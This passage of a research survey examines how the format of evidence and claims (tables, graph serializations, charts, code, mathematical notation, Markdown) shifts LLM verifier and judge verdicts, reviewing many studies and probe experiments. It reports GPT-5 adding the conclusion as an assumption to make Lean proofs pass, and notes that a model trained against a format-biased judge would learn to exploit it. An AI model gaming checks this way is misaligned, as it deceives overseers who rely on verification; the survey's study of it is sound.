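The first three systems read the table and answer directly. The last two use a language model to translate the question into a database query, which a program runs. If someone asks for the ten suppliers with the highest account balances, the query sorts the suppliers by the balance column. The semi-structured table has no such column because the balances are inside sentences, so the query fails or returns the wrong rows. A person reading the table could still find the answer. A fact-checker that runs code on a table would have the same weakness as these two systems.

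The effect of format varies by type of question, which the averages don't show. On 95 simple lookups in short, clean tables, GPT-4o's accuracy was 89.5% with structured tables and 90.5% with semi-structured ones, a difference of one question. On 169 lookups in tables with missing or unclear headings, it fell from 71.6% to 63.3%, a net loss of 14 questions. By McNemar's test, that loss is significant unless more than about 50 answers switched from right to wrong or wrong to right. The other three models that answered directly, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also lost 6.5 to 9.5 points on these tables, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

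The conversion may have caused some of this loss. If a column had no heading, GPT-4o had to guess what it meant when writing the template, and a wrong guess would have misdescribed every value in that column.

### Seven ways to write the same graph

Before a language model can read a knowledge graph as text, the graph's triples must be serialized, or written out as a string. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) compared seven serializations. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each answered 125 questions with every serialization, for 5,250 trials. This study also tested question answering, with the triples as the evidence.

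Plain sentences, a simple table and three specialized notations (Turtle, N-Triples and Cypher) scored almost the same, with F1 between 0.580 and 0.589 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two formats, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, scored lower, at 0.503 and 0.495. Length doesn't explain the difference, since N-Triples was among the five higher-scoring formats despite taking 2,383 tokens on average, nearly four times as many as plain sentences.

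The two weaker formats were also the only ones that did not name the relations in words. They used codes from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, so a model had to know that P166 means "award received". On single-step questions, scores differed by 0.234 across all seven formats but by only 0.021 across the five with readable names. The missing names probably account for much of the gap. Confirming this would require adding names to the JSON-LD and RDF/XML versions and removing them from the others, which Canedo did not do. A reader who doesn't know the codes also gets less information from the coded versions, so this is only partly a test of format.

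Canedo found no measurable effect of serialization on questions that needed three steps, where the spread across the seven formats was only 0.036. But all the questions with three or more steps came from a different benchmark, and the supplied triples contained the full answer for only 16 of its 43 questions. Format can't make much difference when the answer isn't in the evidence, so this is weak evidence that format stops mattering when questions get harder.

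### Misreading and misweighing

Most of the effects so far look like misreading, where the model gets the wrong content from the evidence. A model can also read the evidence correctly but give it more or less weight because of its format, which I'll call misweighing. Suppose the clinic's table lists 120 patients and a newspaper article reports 102. A verifier misreads the table if it takes the table's figure to be 102, and misweighs the evidence if it can quote both figures correctly but accepts the article's because it is in prose.

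Giving evidence too much or too little weight matters when the verifier has something to weigh it against, such as another document or what it learned in training. The experiments that show the verifier one table or chart at a time are therefore a poor test of this problem.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, gave ten models two pieces of evidence that contradicted each other. GPT-4o-mini converted some of the evidence from text into tables, infoboxes (the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles) or triples. The researchers put the evidence in random order and removed facts that a model could already recall without it. In one experiment, they also matched the facts in the text and structured versions. When a model sided with one source, it chose the structured one this often:

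| Structured format | Chosen over text |
|---|---|
| Table | 39.8% |
| Triples | 33.6% |
| Infobox | 23.5% |

The ten models therefore favored text on average over all three alternatives. When the sources were in different formats, the models mentioned the contradiction in only 3% to 24% of answers. They did so more often when both sources were plain text.

The researchers interpret the preference for text as a bias in how models treat evidence. Misreading could produce the same pattern, because a model that has trouble reading an infobox will tend to take its answer from the text. In another test, the researchers replaced many of the brackets and separators in the structured evidence with other characters, and the models chose it less often. The models may have given less weight to untidy data, but such data is also harder to read. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could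 first show the model each source alone, keep only the cases where it reports both correctly, and then show the sources together.

To try to correct the bias, the researchers adjusted three models to give both sources equal attention during processing. The models then mentioned the contradiction more often, but when they took a side, their preference between the formats hardly changed. This gives some support to misweighing, since overlooking one source does not seem to be the main reason for the preference.

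Kumar and colleagues examined whether models fail to take in a chart's information or take it in but fail to use it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct verdict from a model's internal activity. For InternVL3-8B, the probe was right on 82.7% of claims with colored bar charts, while the model was right on 56.2%. The researchers conclude that the models take in the chart's information but don't use it when they reach a verdict.

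The probe could have had an easier task than the model. The 162 claims share 70 charts, so the probe had often trained on other claims about the same chart. If those claims tended to have the same label, the probe could have done well by recognizing the chart. A probe given only the claims did much worse, but this doesn't fully rule out that shortcut, because a claim identifies its chart less directly than the image does.

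A model can still misread a chart even if the information is present inside it. The researchers examined five of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's chart errors, and most involved invented values or entities. Asking that model to describe the chart before judging the claim lowered its score by 13.5 points, while InternVL3-8B's score rose by 4.6. A model that read charts correctly but gave them too little weight should be able to describe them.

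Factors other than format also affect how models weigh evidence. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested models on conflicting text summaries, numerical observations and forecasts from outside tools. Each model had its own consistent way of choosing between them. The models followed cues about which evidence was newest more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable. A verifier that reads several documents may therefore favor a recent article over an old table because of their dates, even if format makes no difference.

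## Does code or mathematical notation change the verdict?

A verifier may have to judge whether a program does its job, or judge a factual claim written as code, such as the assertion about the clinic's 120 patients. Researchers have studied the first task much more than the second. A computer can run code, unlike prose, tables or charts, so the verdict doesn't have to depend on how a language model reads it.

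### Two programs that do the same thing

Here is a short Python program:

```python
def count_patients(visits):
    total = 0
    for visit in visits:
        if not visit.emergency:
            total += 1
    return total
```

And here is another:

```python
def scale(a, b):
    return a * b

def count_patients(qmzrtavw):
    hxplwqen = 0
    for bvkdsuyo in qmzrtavw:
        if not bvkdsuyo.emergency:
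            hxplwqen += 1
    return hxplwqen
```

The second version has random variable names and an unused function, but `count_patients` returns the same number in both. If the task was to count the people who came by appointment, both programs are wrong, because they count someone who came three times as three people. A judge that rejects the first and accepts the second is wrong about the second.

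Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested changes like these. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions to problems from a beginners' programming contest. They removed the comments and asked six general-purpose models whether each program was correct. Then they replaced the variable names with strings of 24 random letters and asked again. The table shows the percentage of Python programs that each model called correct. For incorrect programs, the percentage is 100 minus the reported accuracy, assuming every reply contained a verdict.

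| Judge | Correct programs: original | Renamed | Incorrect programs: original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 87.3 | 36.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.2 | 43.0 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 84.3 | 36.5 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 | 73.0 | 19.3 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 | 50.0 | 16.5 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 19.0 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Every judge accepted more programs after the renaming, whether or not the programs worked. Most of this change does not show up in overall accuracy, because gains on correct programs offset losses on incorrect ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 8.8 percentage points more of the correct programs and 11.7 points more of the incorrect ones, but its overall accuracy only fell from 72.5% to 71.0%. Results in the other languages were less uniform. Across all five languages, renaming made judges more lenient in 80% of comparisons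 and changed accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, up or down.

Moon and colleagues suggest that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. When the researchers varied the length of random names, Gemini 2.0 Flash became stricter with one-letter names and more lenient with names of two or more letters, increasingly so as they got longer. Meaningless names could also lead a judge to accept a program by making its bugs harder to find, but that can't be the whole explanation, because one-letter names carry no more meaning than long random ones.

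Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding several did. Adding eight made the Python programs about six times as long and raised Gemini's acceptance rate from 79.7% to 89.3% for correct programs and from 36.5% to 53.4% for incorrect ones.

Comments had larger effects than either change. Adding the comment "correct code" raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 16.5% to 41.9%. But that comment makes a claim about the program, so adding it isn't a change of format. Renaming is closer to a format change, but Moon and colleagues did not test pure layout, such as indentation style.

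### Tests that the judge only imagines

Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and then work through the program using them. Renaming still raised Gemini's acceptance of incorrect Python programs by 7.4 points, compared with 11.7 without the tests. For correct programs, the rise was 5.7 points with the tests and 4.7 without. With the tests, accuracy on the original programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

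The judge predicted what the program would return on these tests instead of running them, so it could misread the program in the same way as before. It could also write down a wrong expected output.

All of these judges are now old. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested twelve current models on matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. The models rejected 2% to 59% of the correct designs, but eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. If current judges mostly err by being too strict, a cosmetic change that makes them more lenient may do less harm than it did to Gemini 2.0 Flash. But that test did not vary the code's appearance. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) did vary it, and still found that renaming can change a model's conclusions about code whose behavior stays the same.

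The judge's instructions can affect its verdict as much as the code does. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) left the code unchanged and added irrelevant cues to the prompt. A distracting cue lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5% when comparing test code. One general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required form only about 44% of the time, so unreadable replies could distort any comparison of code styles.

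### The same claim as a test and as a sentence

*Impact Is Not Invalidation* (Anand, 2026) comes closest to directly testing factual claims written as code. An AI coding assistant may store facts about a piece of software, and these can become false when someone changes the software. Anand collected such facts as Python test functions that passed before a change. Anand then gave a model one test function and the change to the source code, and asked whether the claim still held. Running the test on the changed software determined the correct answer.

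Anand also had each test function rewritten as prose by a process that couldn't see the change. One rewrite includes the sentence "It supports unhashable types like lists." The model then judged the same 604 claims, 151 of which had become false. When it said a claim had become false, it was right 79.4% of the time with code and 71.1% with prose.

The model judged 46 claims correctly only when they were written as code and 26 only when they were written as prose. Since there are only two possible verdicts, all 72 verdicts flipped between formats, a rate of 12%. Accuracy was only 20 claims, or 3.3 points, higher with code, though the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02). Anand doesn't report how many verdicts would have changed if the model had read the same version twice.

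Some of the 72 flips are probably not errors caused by format. A test function specifies exact values, while a sentence about it may describe only the general behavior. If a change alters one of those values, the test fails but the sentence may still be true, and a model that accepts the sentence is marked wrong. Anand acknowledges that the prose loses detail. The comparison also used only the cheapest of the five models in the study.

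The notation affects the verdict much less than the question the model is asked. When the same model was given the claim as code but had to say whether the change preserved the software's behavior, only 30.1% of its warnings were correct.

*Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) contains a much smaller test. A model trained to detect contradictions made several errors on statements in simplified English and none after the researchers rewrote them in propositional logic. This preliminary experiment covered one simple problem, so it provides little evidence about how often logical notation helps.

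Both results favor the more formal version, but neither involves an ordinary fact about the world. No published experiment seems to compare a verifier's verdicts on a claim like the clinic's when it is written as a sentence and as code, with the same evidence. Claims about software may also suit code unusually well, since code is their subject.

### One geometry problem in three notations

Mathematics makes it easier to write the same content in several ways. For example, a problem whose answer is 30 could ask for the area of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, give the triangle's corners as (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 12), or describe two sides as vectors and ask for half the length of their cross product. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven models on GeoRepEval, a set of 158 high-school problems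 each written in all three forms (Euclidean, coordinate and vector).

Their main measure, Invariance@3, is the share of problems that a model solves in all three forms. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there are N problems:

Invariance@3 = (1/N) × Σ c(Euclidean) × c(coordinate) × c(vector)

A single wrong answer makes the product zero, so Invariance@3 can't be higher than the model's accuracy in its weakest form.

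| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | Invariance@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.462 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.401 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.392 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.044 |

Vector form was the hardest for most models. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 25 problems in Euclidean form that it failed in vector form, and only 4 the other way round. The gap between the two forms was statistically significant for six of the eleven models.

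Low Invariance@3 values are weaker evidence of sensitivity to format than they appear, because a model's accuracy also limits them. Llama scored 0.044 mostly because it could solve few of the problems in any form. Claude's 0.401 is close to the maximum of 0.46 that its vector accuracy allows, so most of the problems it solved with vectors were ones it could solve in every form.

Jawandhia and colleagues also asked six models to convert coordinate and vector problems into Euclidean form before solving them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on vector problems rose from 0.45 to 0.97, which the researchers take as evidence that the original notation had lowered its accuracy. But its accuracy on Euclidean problems, which needed no conversion, also rose, from 0.58 to 0.95, so something else in the procedure must have helped, perhaps the second pass through the problem. The vector gain was 52 points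 and the Euclidean gain was 37, so the conversion could explain about 15 points.

### From solving to verifying

GeoRepEval tests whether models can solve problems, not whether they can judge answers. A verifier that has to solve the problem before judging an answer would probably also make more mistakes with vectors, but the results don't show whether those mistakes would be false acceptances or false rejections. The results also have little bearing on a verifier that has a reference solution, since it can compare the answer with the reference without solving the problem. The same measure could also be used for verifiers. An experimenter could show a verifier the same proof in three notations and count how often it is right about all three.

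The researchers' scoring shows how notation can affect a verifier. Their program compared answers as text or simple numbers, and it sometimes failed to treat "1/2" and "0.5" as equal. For this and similar reasons, people had to review 15–20% of the answers.

Language models are now good at recognizing equivalent answers written in different notation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on research mathematics. MathArena used to compare final answers using a conventional algebra program, which became unreliable as the problems got harder. Its new LLM judge agreed with the correct label on 99.65% of past answers, so differences in notation can have caused very few errors, at least when the judge is given the correct answer.

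Grading a whole proof is much harder. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts passed 67.7% of a set of university-level proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Notation could easily affect the verdicts of a judge that makes errors this large, but the gap in pass rates doesn't show whether it did.

### Running the code or checking the proof

A language model that reads a program predicts what it will do. Running the program shows the actual result, which doesn't depend on the variable names. Both versions of `count_patients` return the same number for every list of visits, so they pass and fail the same tests. But running a program only checks the inputs that someone tries, so a program that passes a hundred tests can still fail on another input.

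A formal proof covers every case. In a language such as Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in precise notation, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, regardless of the proof's layout or variable names. But the formal statement may not mean the same thing as the original claim.

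*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with a standard theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The theorem holds only if the set contains at least one point, but the English sentence omits this condition. A literal translation into Lean omits it too and is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Lean will never accept a proof of the false statement, so someone is likely to notice the mistake.

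A mistranslation is more dangerous when it is true. The theorem is that there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point y. Suppose the translator swaps the order and writes that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself. Lean accepts the proof, and its verdict doesn't show that the original theorem remains unproved.

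*FaithformBench* (2026) sorts such failures into three kinds: a valid claim becomes a false formal statement, an invalid claim becomes a true one, or the meaning shifts in some other way. The second is the worst for a verifier, because the checker then certifies a corrected version of a false claim. The model that corrected false triples when turning them into sentences made the same kind of error. Searching for a counterexample can expose the first kind of failure but not the second.

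### Who checks the translation?

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 would distort logic problems when translating them into Lean to make a proof succeed. The models translated 303 problems and were asked to prove or refute the conclusions. When one model handled both the translation and the proof in a single pass, the researchers found no evidence of systematic distortion, even with prompts meant to encourage it.

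When the researchers fixed the translation first and asked for the proof separately, GPT-5 added assumptions of its own 107 times in 909 runs. In more than half of the cases they analyzed, the added assumption was the conclusion itself, which makes the proof worthless. Comparing the two stages exposes the added assumptions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely added any, but it sometimes mistranslated the problem in the first stage, and the comparison can't reveal that error.

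In one of its single-pass answers, DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, then proved a conclusion that was false in the original problem. Lean accepted the proof because it was valid under the mistranslation, and the LLM judge checking the translations also missed the error.

Many systems nevertheless rely on LLM judges for this step. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a translation counts as faithful if Lean can read it and two judges each give it at least 9 out of 10. A baseline in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) has a model translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. The judge then doesn't have to compare prose with code, but the model could hide a mistake by correcting it on the way back. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues,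 2026) instead matches individual phrases with parts of the formal statement and states the assumptions behind each match. A disagreement then concerns a particular phrase, which is easier to check than a single verdict on the whole statement.

In MathArena, a person experienced in Lean compares each formal statement with its source, and a separate tool stops the model from altering the statement while proving it. The main remaining risk is human error, and every claim requires an expert's time.

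Claims about ordinary facts need the same comparison. A computer can run the clinic's assertion on the patient records, but someone still has to check that the function counts people, not visits.

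## Why does format affect the verdict?

A change of format could change a verdict for several reasons. The new version may have lost content or become harder to read. It may look less like the text the model learned from. Or the format may have accompanied good answers during training, so that the model treats it as a sign of quality. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
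|---|---|
| Missing or hard-to-read content | The verifier also makes mistakes when asked only to report what the text contains, and restoring the content removes the effect |
| Familiarity | Verdicts become less accurate as the text becomes less like training data, even if nothing is missing |
| Learned association | A judge favors whichever format accompanied better answers in training, and retraining can change the preference |

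More than one explanation can apply at once. A rare notation, for example, may be both unfamiliar and hard to read.

### Missing or hard-to-read content

Some effects of format can be explained without bias. For example, rewriting a claim as a triple can change the verdict if the triple omits the year. The clearest case is the two systems that query tables. When researchers moved columns out of the tables and into sentences, these systems lost far more accuracy than the other models because their queries relied on those columns.

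The effect of charts is harder to explain. The charts evidently contained enough information for a person, so the models may have had trouble reading them. The probe of InternVL3-8B suggests that this model also took in some information it didn't use.

### Familiarity

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the familiarity explanation on ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them, negating them, or putting them in Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"). They then measured how well they could still tell true statements from false ones using the models' internal activity.

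Their main tool was also a probe, the kind of simple classifier used in the chart experiment. At each layer, Llama 3.1 8B represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers recorded this list for the last token of each statement and trained a probe to predict from it whether the statement was true. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of these lists, which researchers often call a truth direction.

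The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a text was. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. To check whether perplexity reflects how common a text is, the researchers used OLMo, a model with public training data, and counted how often short sequences from the statements appeared in that data. Across 12 versions of one dataset, the correlation between perplexity and the logarithm of these counts was −0.69, so less common text tended to have higher perplexity.

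For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC on simple factual statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. The researchers trained and tested a new probe on each altered version, so the decline isn't only due to differences between training and test text. The decline was about as steep for exam questions the model had answered correctly as for the full set.

The effect varied a lot between models. For Gemma 3 4B, the estimated decline was no larger than its reported margin of error on any of the four datasets. Translation into French or Spanish lowered Llama 3.1 8B's AUC without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, at least as measured by perplexity, can't be the only cause. Models weren't reliably more robust on subjects with better coverage in the training data. Some alterations, such as inserting a punctuation mark every five characters, would also make a statement harder for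 people to read.

### From a probe to a verdict

A probe shows what a classifier can extract from a model's activity, but the model may not use that information to reach its verdict. Haller and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly whether each statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. This test is close to fact-checking without evidence. The AUC of these replies also fell as perplexity rose.

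But the probe results and the replies did not always match. For Llama 3.1 8B, negating the statements had no effect on the probes but made the replies noticeably worse. Among the Llama 3 models, the largest had the steepest decline in probe AUC, which would suggest that its verdicts were the least robust, but its replies were slightly more robust than those of smaller models.

AUC also doesn't reflect a format change that makes a model more likely to accept every statement, true or false. Many verdicts may change while the ranking of statements, which determines AUC, stays the same. Cautious wording and random variable names both had roughly this effect on verifiers.

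The subject of a statement may matter more than its form. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) retrained probes with made-up statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", labelled as true. This flipped up to 40% of the probes' truth judgments, while labelling statements about well-known fictional worlds as true flipped at most 8.2%. The made-up statements closely resembled real ones in their letter patterns, so their form doesn't explain the difference. If familiarity with the subject explains it, reformatting a well-known fact may do little. However, the experiment didn't test this directly, because it changed only the probes' labels and didn't reformat any statements.

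### Do truth directions carry over?

If a model represented truth differently in sentences and tables, its verdicts could differ even when it read the same facts in both. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports differences of this kind between tasks. The researchers trained linear probes on seven datasets to distinguish a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Most probes did much worse on other datasets. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on one another's data, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well.

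"Orthogonal" somewhat overstates the result. Azizian and colleagues call directions near-orthogonal when their cosine similarity is below 0.5, but a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. In the 3,584-dimensional space they studied, two random directions would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of near-orthogonality. In two small models, the directions for three benchmarks had similarities below 0.15, although a third model showed partial alignment.

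A model can have a general truth direction even if a probe trained on one task fails on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on one type of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, such as definitions, also worked on others, such as logic, but failed when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them, so a general direction does exist.

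That general direction may play little part in the model's answers. Pushing the model's activity along it made the answers slightly worse, while pushing the activity along a direction specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers.

These studies compare tasks, not formats. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, by Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), comes closer to comparing formats. Probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer considerably, so the poor transfer was probably due partly to where in the conversation the probe was applied. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or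 "or". An experimenter could test the effect of format directly by training a probe on sentences and applying it to the same facts in table rows.

### Do judges prefer predictable text?

Familiarity could also affect a judge's preferences. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it.

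*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the other judges. Same-family text was also about twice as predictable per token to the judges. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but the paper doesn't treat this as proof that predictability causes the effect.

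Other results show that predictability is at most part of the explanation:

- In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between preference and perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge's bias towards English over Chinese answers remained when perplexity was equal.
- In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favored their own work among the texts they found most predictable. The effect was clear on a coding benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 would mean no preference), but tiny on a health one, at 1.03.
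- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that scores changed when only the stated author changed. The text was identical, so its predictability can't explain the change.

Two results on format also fit this explanation poorly. Models did about as well answering questions from three specialized graph notations as from plain sentences, although the notations are surely rarer in training data. When researchers replaced variable names with strings of 24 random letters, which are very hard to predict, code judges accepted more programs.

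### Formatting as a sign of quality

If people tend to choose answers with lists, a model trained on their choices may learn to favor lists even when they don't help. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the preference data used to train four reward models. When only one of two answers had list-style formatting, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

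The researchers then tested the reward models and three LLM judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in structure. An LLM rewrote each answer as a list, then rewrote the list as prose. Because the LLM had written both versions, other effects of rewriting were less likely to distort the comparison. The models preferred the list 89.5% of the time.

Answers in the training data also differed in content, so the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% doesn't show that training exaggerated people's preference for structure. People also preferred structure on the controlled pairs, where the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of cases, the lowest rate for any of the five features studied.

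Majority voting can make a preference look stronger than it is. If each person has a 75% chance of choosing the list, the majority in a group of three will choose it 84% of the time. Soumik's two readers only slightly preferred Markdown, so it is still unclear how much people favor formatting.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on pairs in which an answer with an added list lost to a better answer. This weakened the preference for lists so much that disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The experiment shows that training data can change the preference, but not that the data caused it originally, since retraining might weaken a preference whatever its source. A stronger test would train models from the start on data in which answers with lists won and lost equally often.

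A judge may also prefer formatting because it makes an answer easier to use. Several tests could separate this benefit from a learned association:

| Test | If formatting is only a cue | If it improves readability |
|---|---|---|
| Put bullets and bold type where they don't help, such as in the middle of a sentence | The preference remains | The preference disappears or reverses |
| Ask which version is more accurate when the content is the same | The preference remains | The judge declares a tie |
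| Time people as they look up facts in each version | The judge prefers formatting even where it saves no time | The preference is strongest where people save the most time |
| Ask the judge factual questions about each version | It answers equally well from both | It answers better from the formatted version |

Existing results don't settle why format affects the verdict. Judges favor Markdown least in creative writing, where headings help readers less, but successful stories in the training data probably contain fewer headings too, so either could explain the pattern.

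### What happens inside a biased judge

Explanations based on familiarity and learned association address why a model responds to a cue, but not how the cue changes the score inside the model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Inside the Unfair Judge* using seven kinds of cue, including notes about other reviewers' opinions, citations and claims of careful revision.

Seven judges scored answers from 1 to 10 with and without the cues. Negative cues lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score by 0.85 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.36. Positive cues had much smaller effects. Human raters checked six of the seven kinds of cue and saw almost no difference in quality.

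The researchers looked for a bias direction in three open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They recorded the model's activity at the last token, with and without a cue.
2. They kept the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points.
3. They calculated the typical difference in activity, or trained a classifier to separate biased activity from normal activity. Either method gives a direction, v.
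4. They changed the activity h at one layer to h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the change, and let the model finish its verdict.

Adding the bias direction for a negative cue lowered the scores of answers that had no cue. For the note about other reviewers, scores shifted by 3.43 points, compared with an average of 0.31 for random directions of the same size. Across the six cases tested, the bias direction had about 6 to 11 times the effect of a random one. For three negative cues, subtracting the bias direction from answers with the cue removed 52% to 62% of the shift.

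Because the researchers chose pairs with large score changes, the direction might just represent a lower score. To check, they swapped directions between cues. A direction from another cue had at most half the effect of the cue's own direction, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random one. The directions therefore seem partly specific to each cue and partly shared.

The bias directions also helped predict which scores a cue would lower. A simple linear model used them to identify answers that would lose at least one point, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not in its training data. An LLM given only the text reached 0.63. A more complex predictor did better on benchmarks from its training data, at 0.93, but fell to 0.75 on the new ones.

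This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the activity changed the scores. It shows that the direction is enough to bias a score, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that cues normally work through it. None of the cues involved Markdown, tables or code. Repeating the procedure on prose and Markdown versions of the same answers would show whether format has a similar direction.

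### When the requested answer format changes

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of output format. The same model can reach different verdicts depending on whether it has to give a rating or answer yes or no. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

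In five open models, the researchers traced the components that affect a rating and those that affect a yes-or-no verdict. They call the components that affect both the Latent Evaluator. They call the others Task Formatters, which turn the judgment into a particular reply, such as "4" or "Yes". Disabling the shared components destroyed the models' ability to rate. In four of the models, it usually harmed factual knowledge less than disabling the same number of random components.

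The researchers then copied the shared components' activity from a prompt that produced a top rating into one that would normally produce "No". If those components carry the judgment, the answer should change to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, it did at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks. But across all the models, the transfer changed more than half of the verdicts in only 7 of 24 model-task combinations, five of them in Qwen2.5-7B.

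Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the formatters, but acknowledge that the supposedly shared activity may depend on the answer format in those cases. Pushing the shared components along a single direction still changed the output, which gives their view some additional support. But the transfer test alone is weak support if a success counts as evidence for a shared evaluator and a failure counts only as evidence of a selective formatter.

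Differences between formatters also can't easily explain why a claim gets different verdicts as a sentence and as a table row. If the verifier has to reply in the same format both times, it presumably uses the same formatter.

### Which explanation fits which format?

| Change | Most likely explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moving table columns into sentences, for a system that runs queries | Missing columns | Experiment |
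| Dropping dates and restrictions from triples | Missing information | Partly experiment: adding qualifiers raised scores, but the tools also differed in other ways |
| Replacing relation names with codes in a graph | Missing information | Conjecture: the researchers did not test the same formats with the names restored |
| Replacing a table with a chart | Harder reading, and perhaps information the model doesn't use | Experiment for the gap, conjecture for the cause |
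| Adding lists or Markdown to an answer | Learned association, possibly with a real readability benefit | Retraining experiment for reward models, conjecture for other judges |
| Adding typos or changing the word order | Familiarity or harder reading | Experiment for the effect, which does not separate the two causes |
| Using long random variable names | Learned association between long names and sophistication | Conjecture, with some support from tests of different name lengths |
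| Asking for a rating instead of yes or no | Differences in how the model produces its reply | Experiment, with clear results mainly in one model |

The table omits claims that keep all their content when rewritten as a triple or table row, because none of the explanations has been tested directly on them. An experimenter could measure the perplexity of each version, ask the verifier to restate the claim, and then run the verifier repeatedly on both versions. If verdicts changed mostly where the restatement was wrong, misreading would be the likely cause. If they changed mostly where perplexity rose but the restatement was still right, the verifier's unfamiliarity with the format would be more likely.

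## What does format dependence mean for AI systems that check other AI systems?

The harm from a format effect depends on why an answer has the format it does. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10 and adds half a point for Markdown. If a developer compares two models that both mix Markdown and plain text at random, the bonus mostly cancels out. If only one of the models writes in Markdown, it gets the bonus every time. If the developer trains a model to raise its score from this judge, the model will probably learn to use Markdown.

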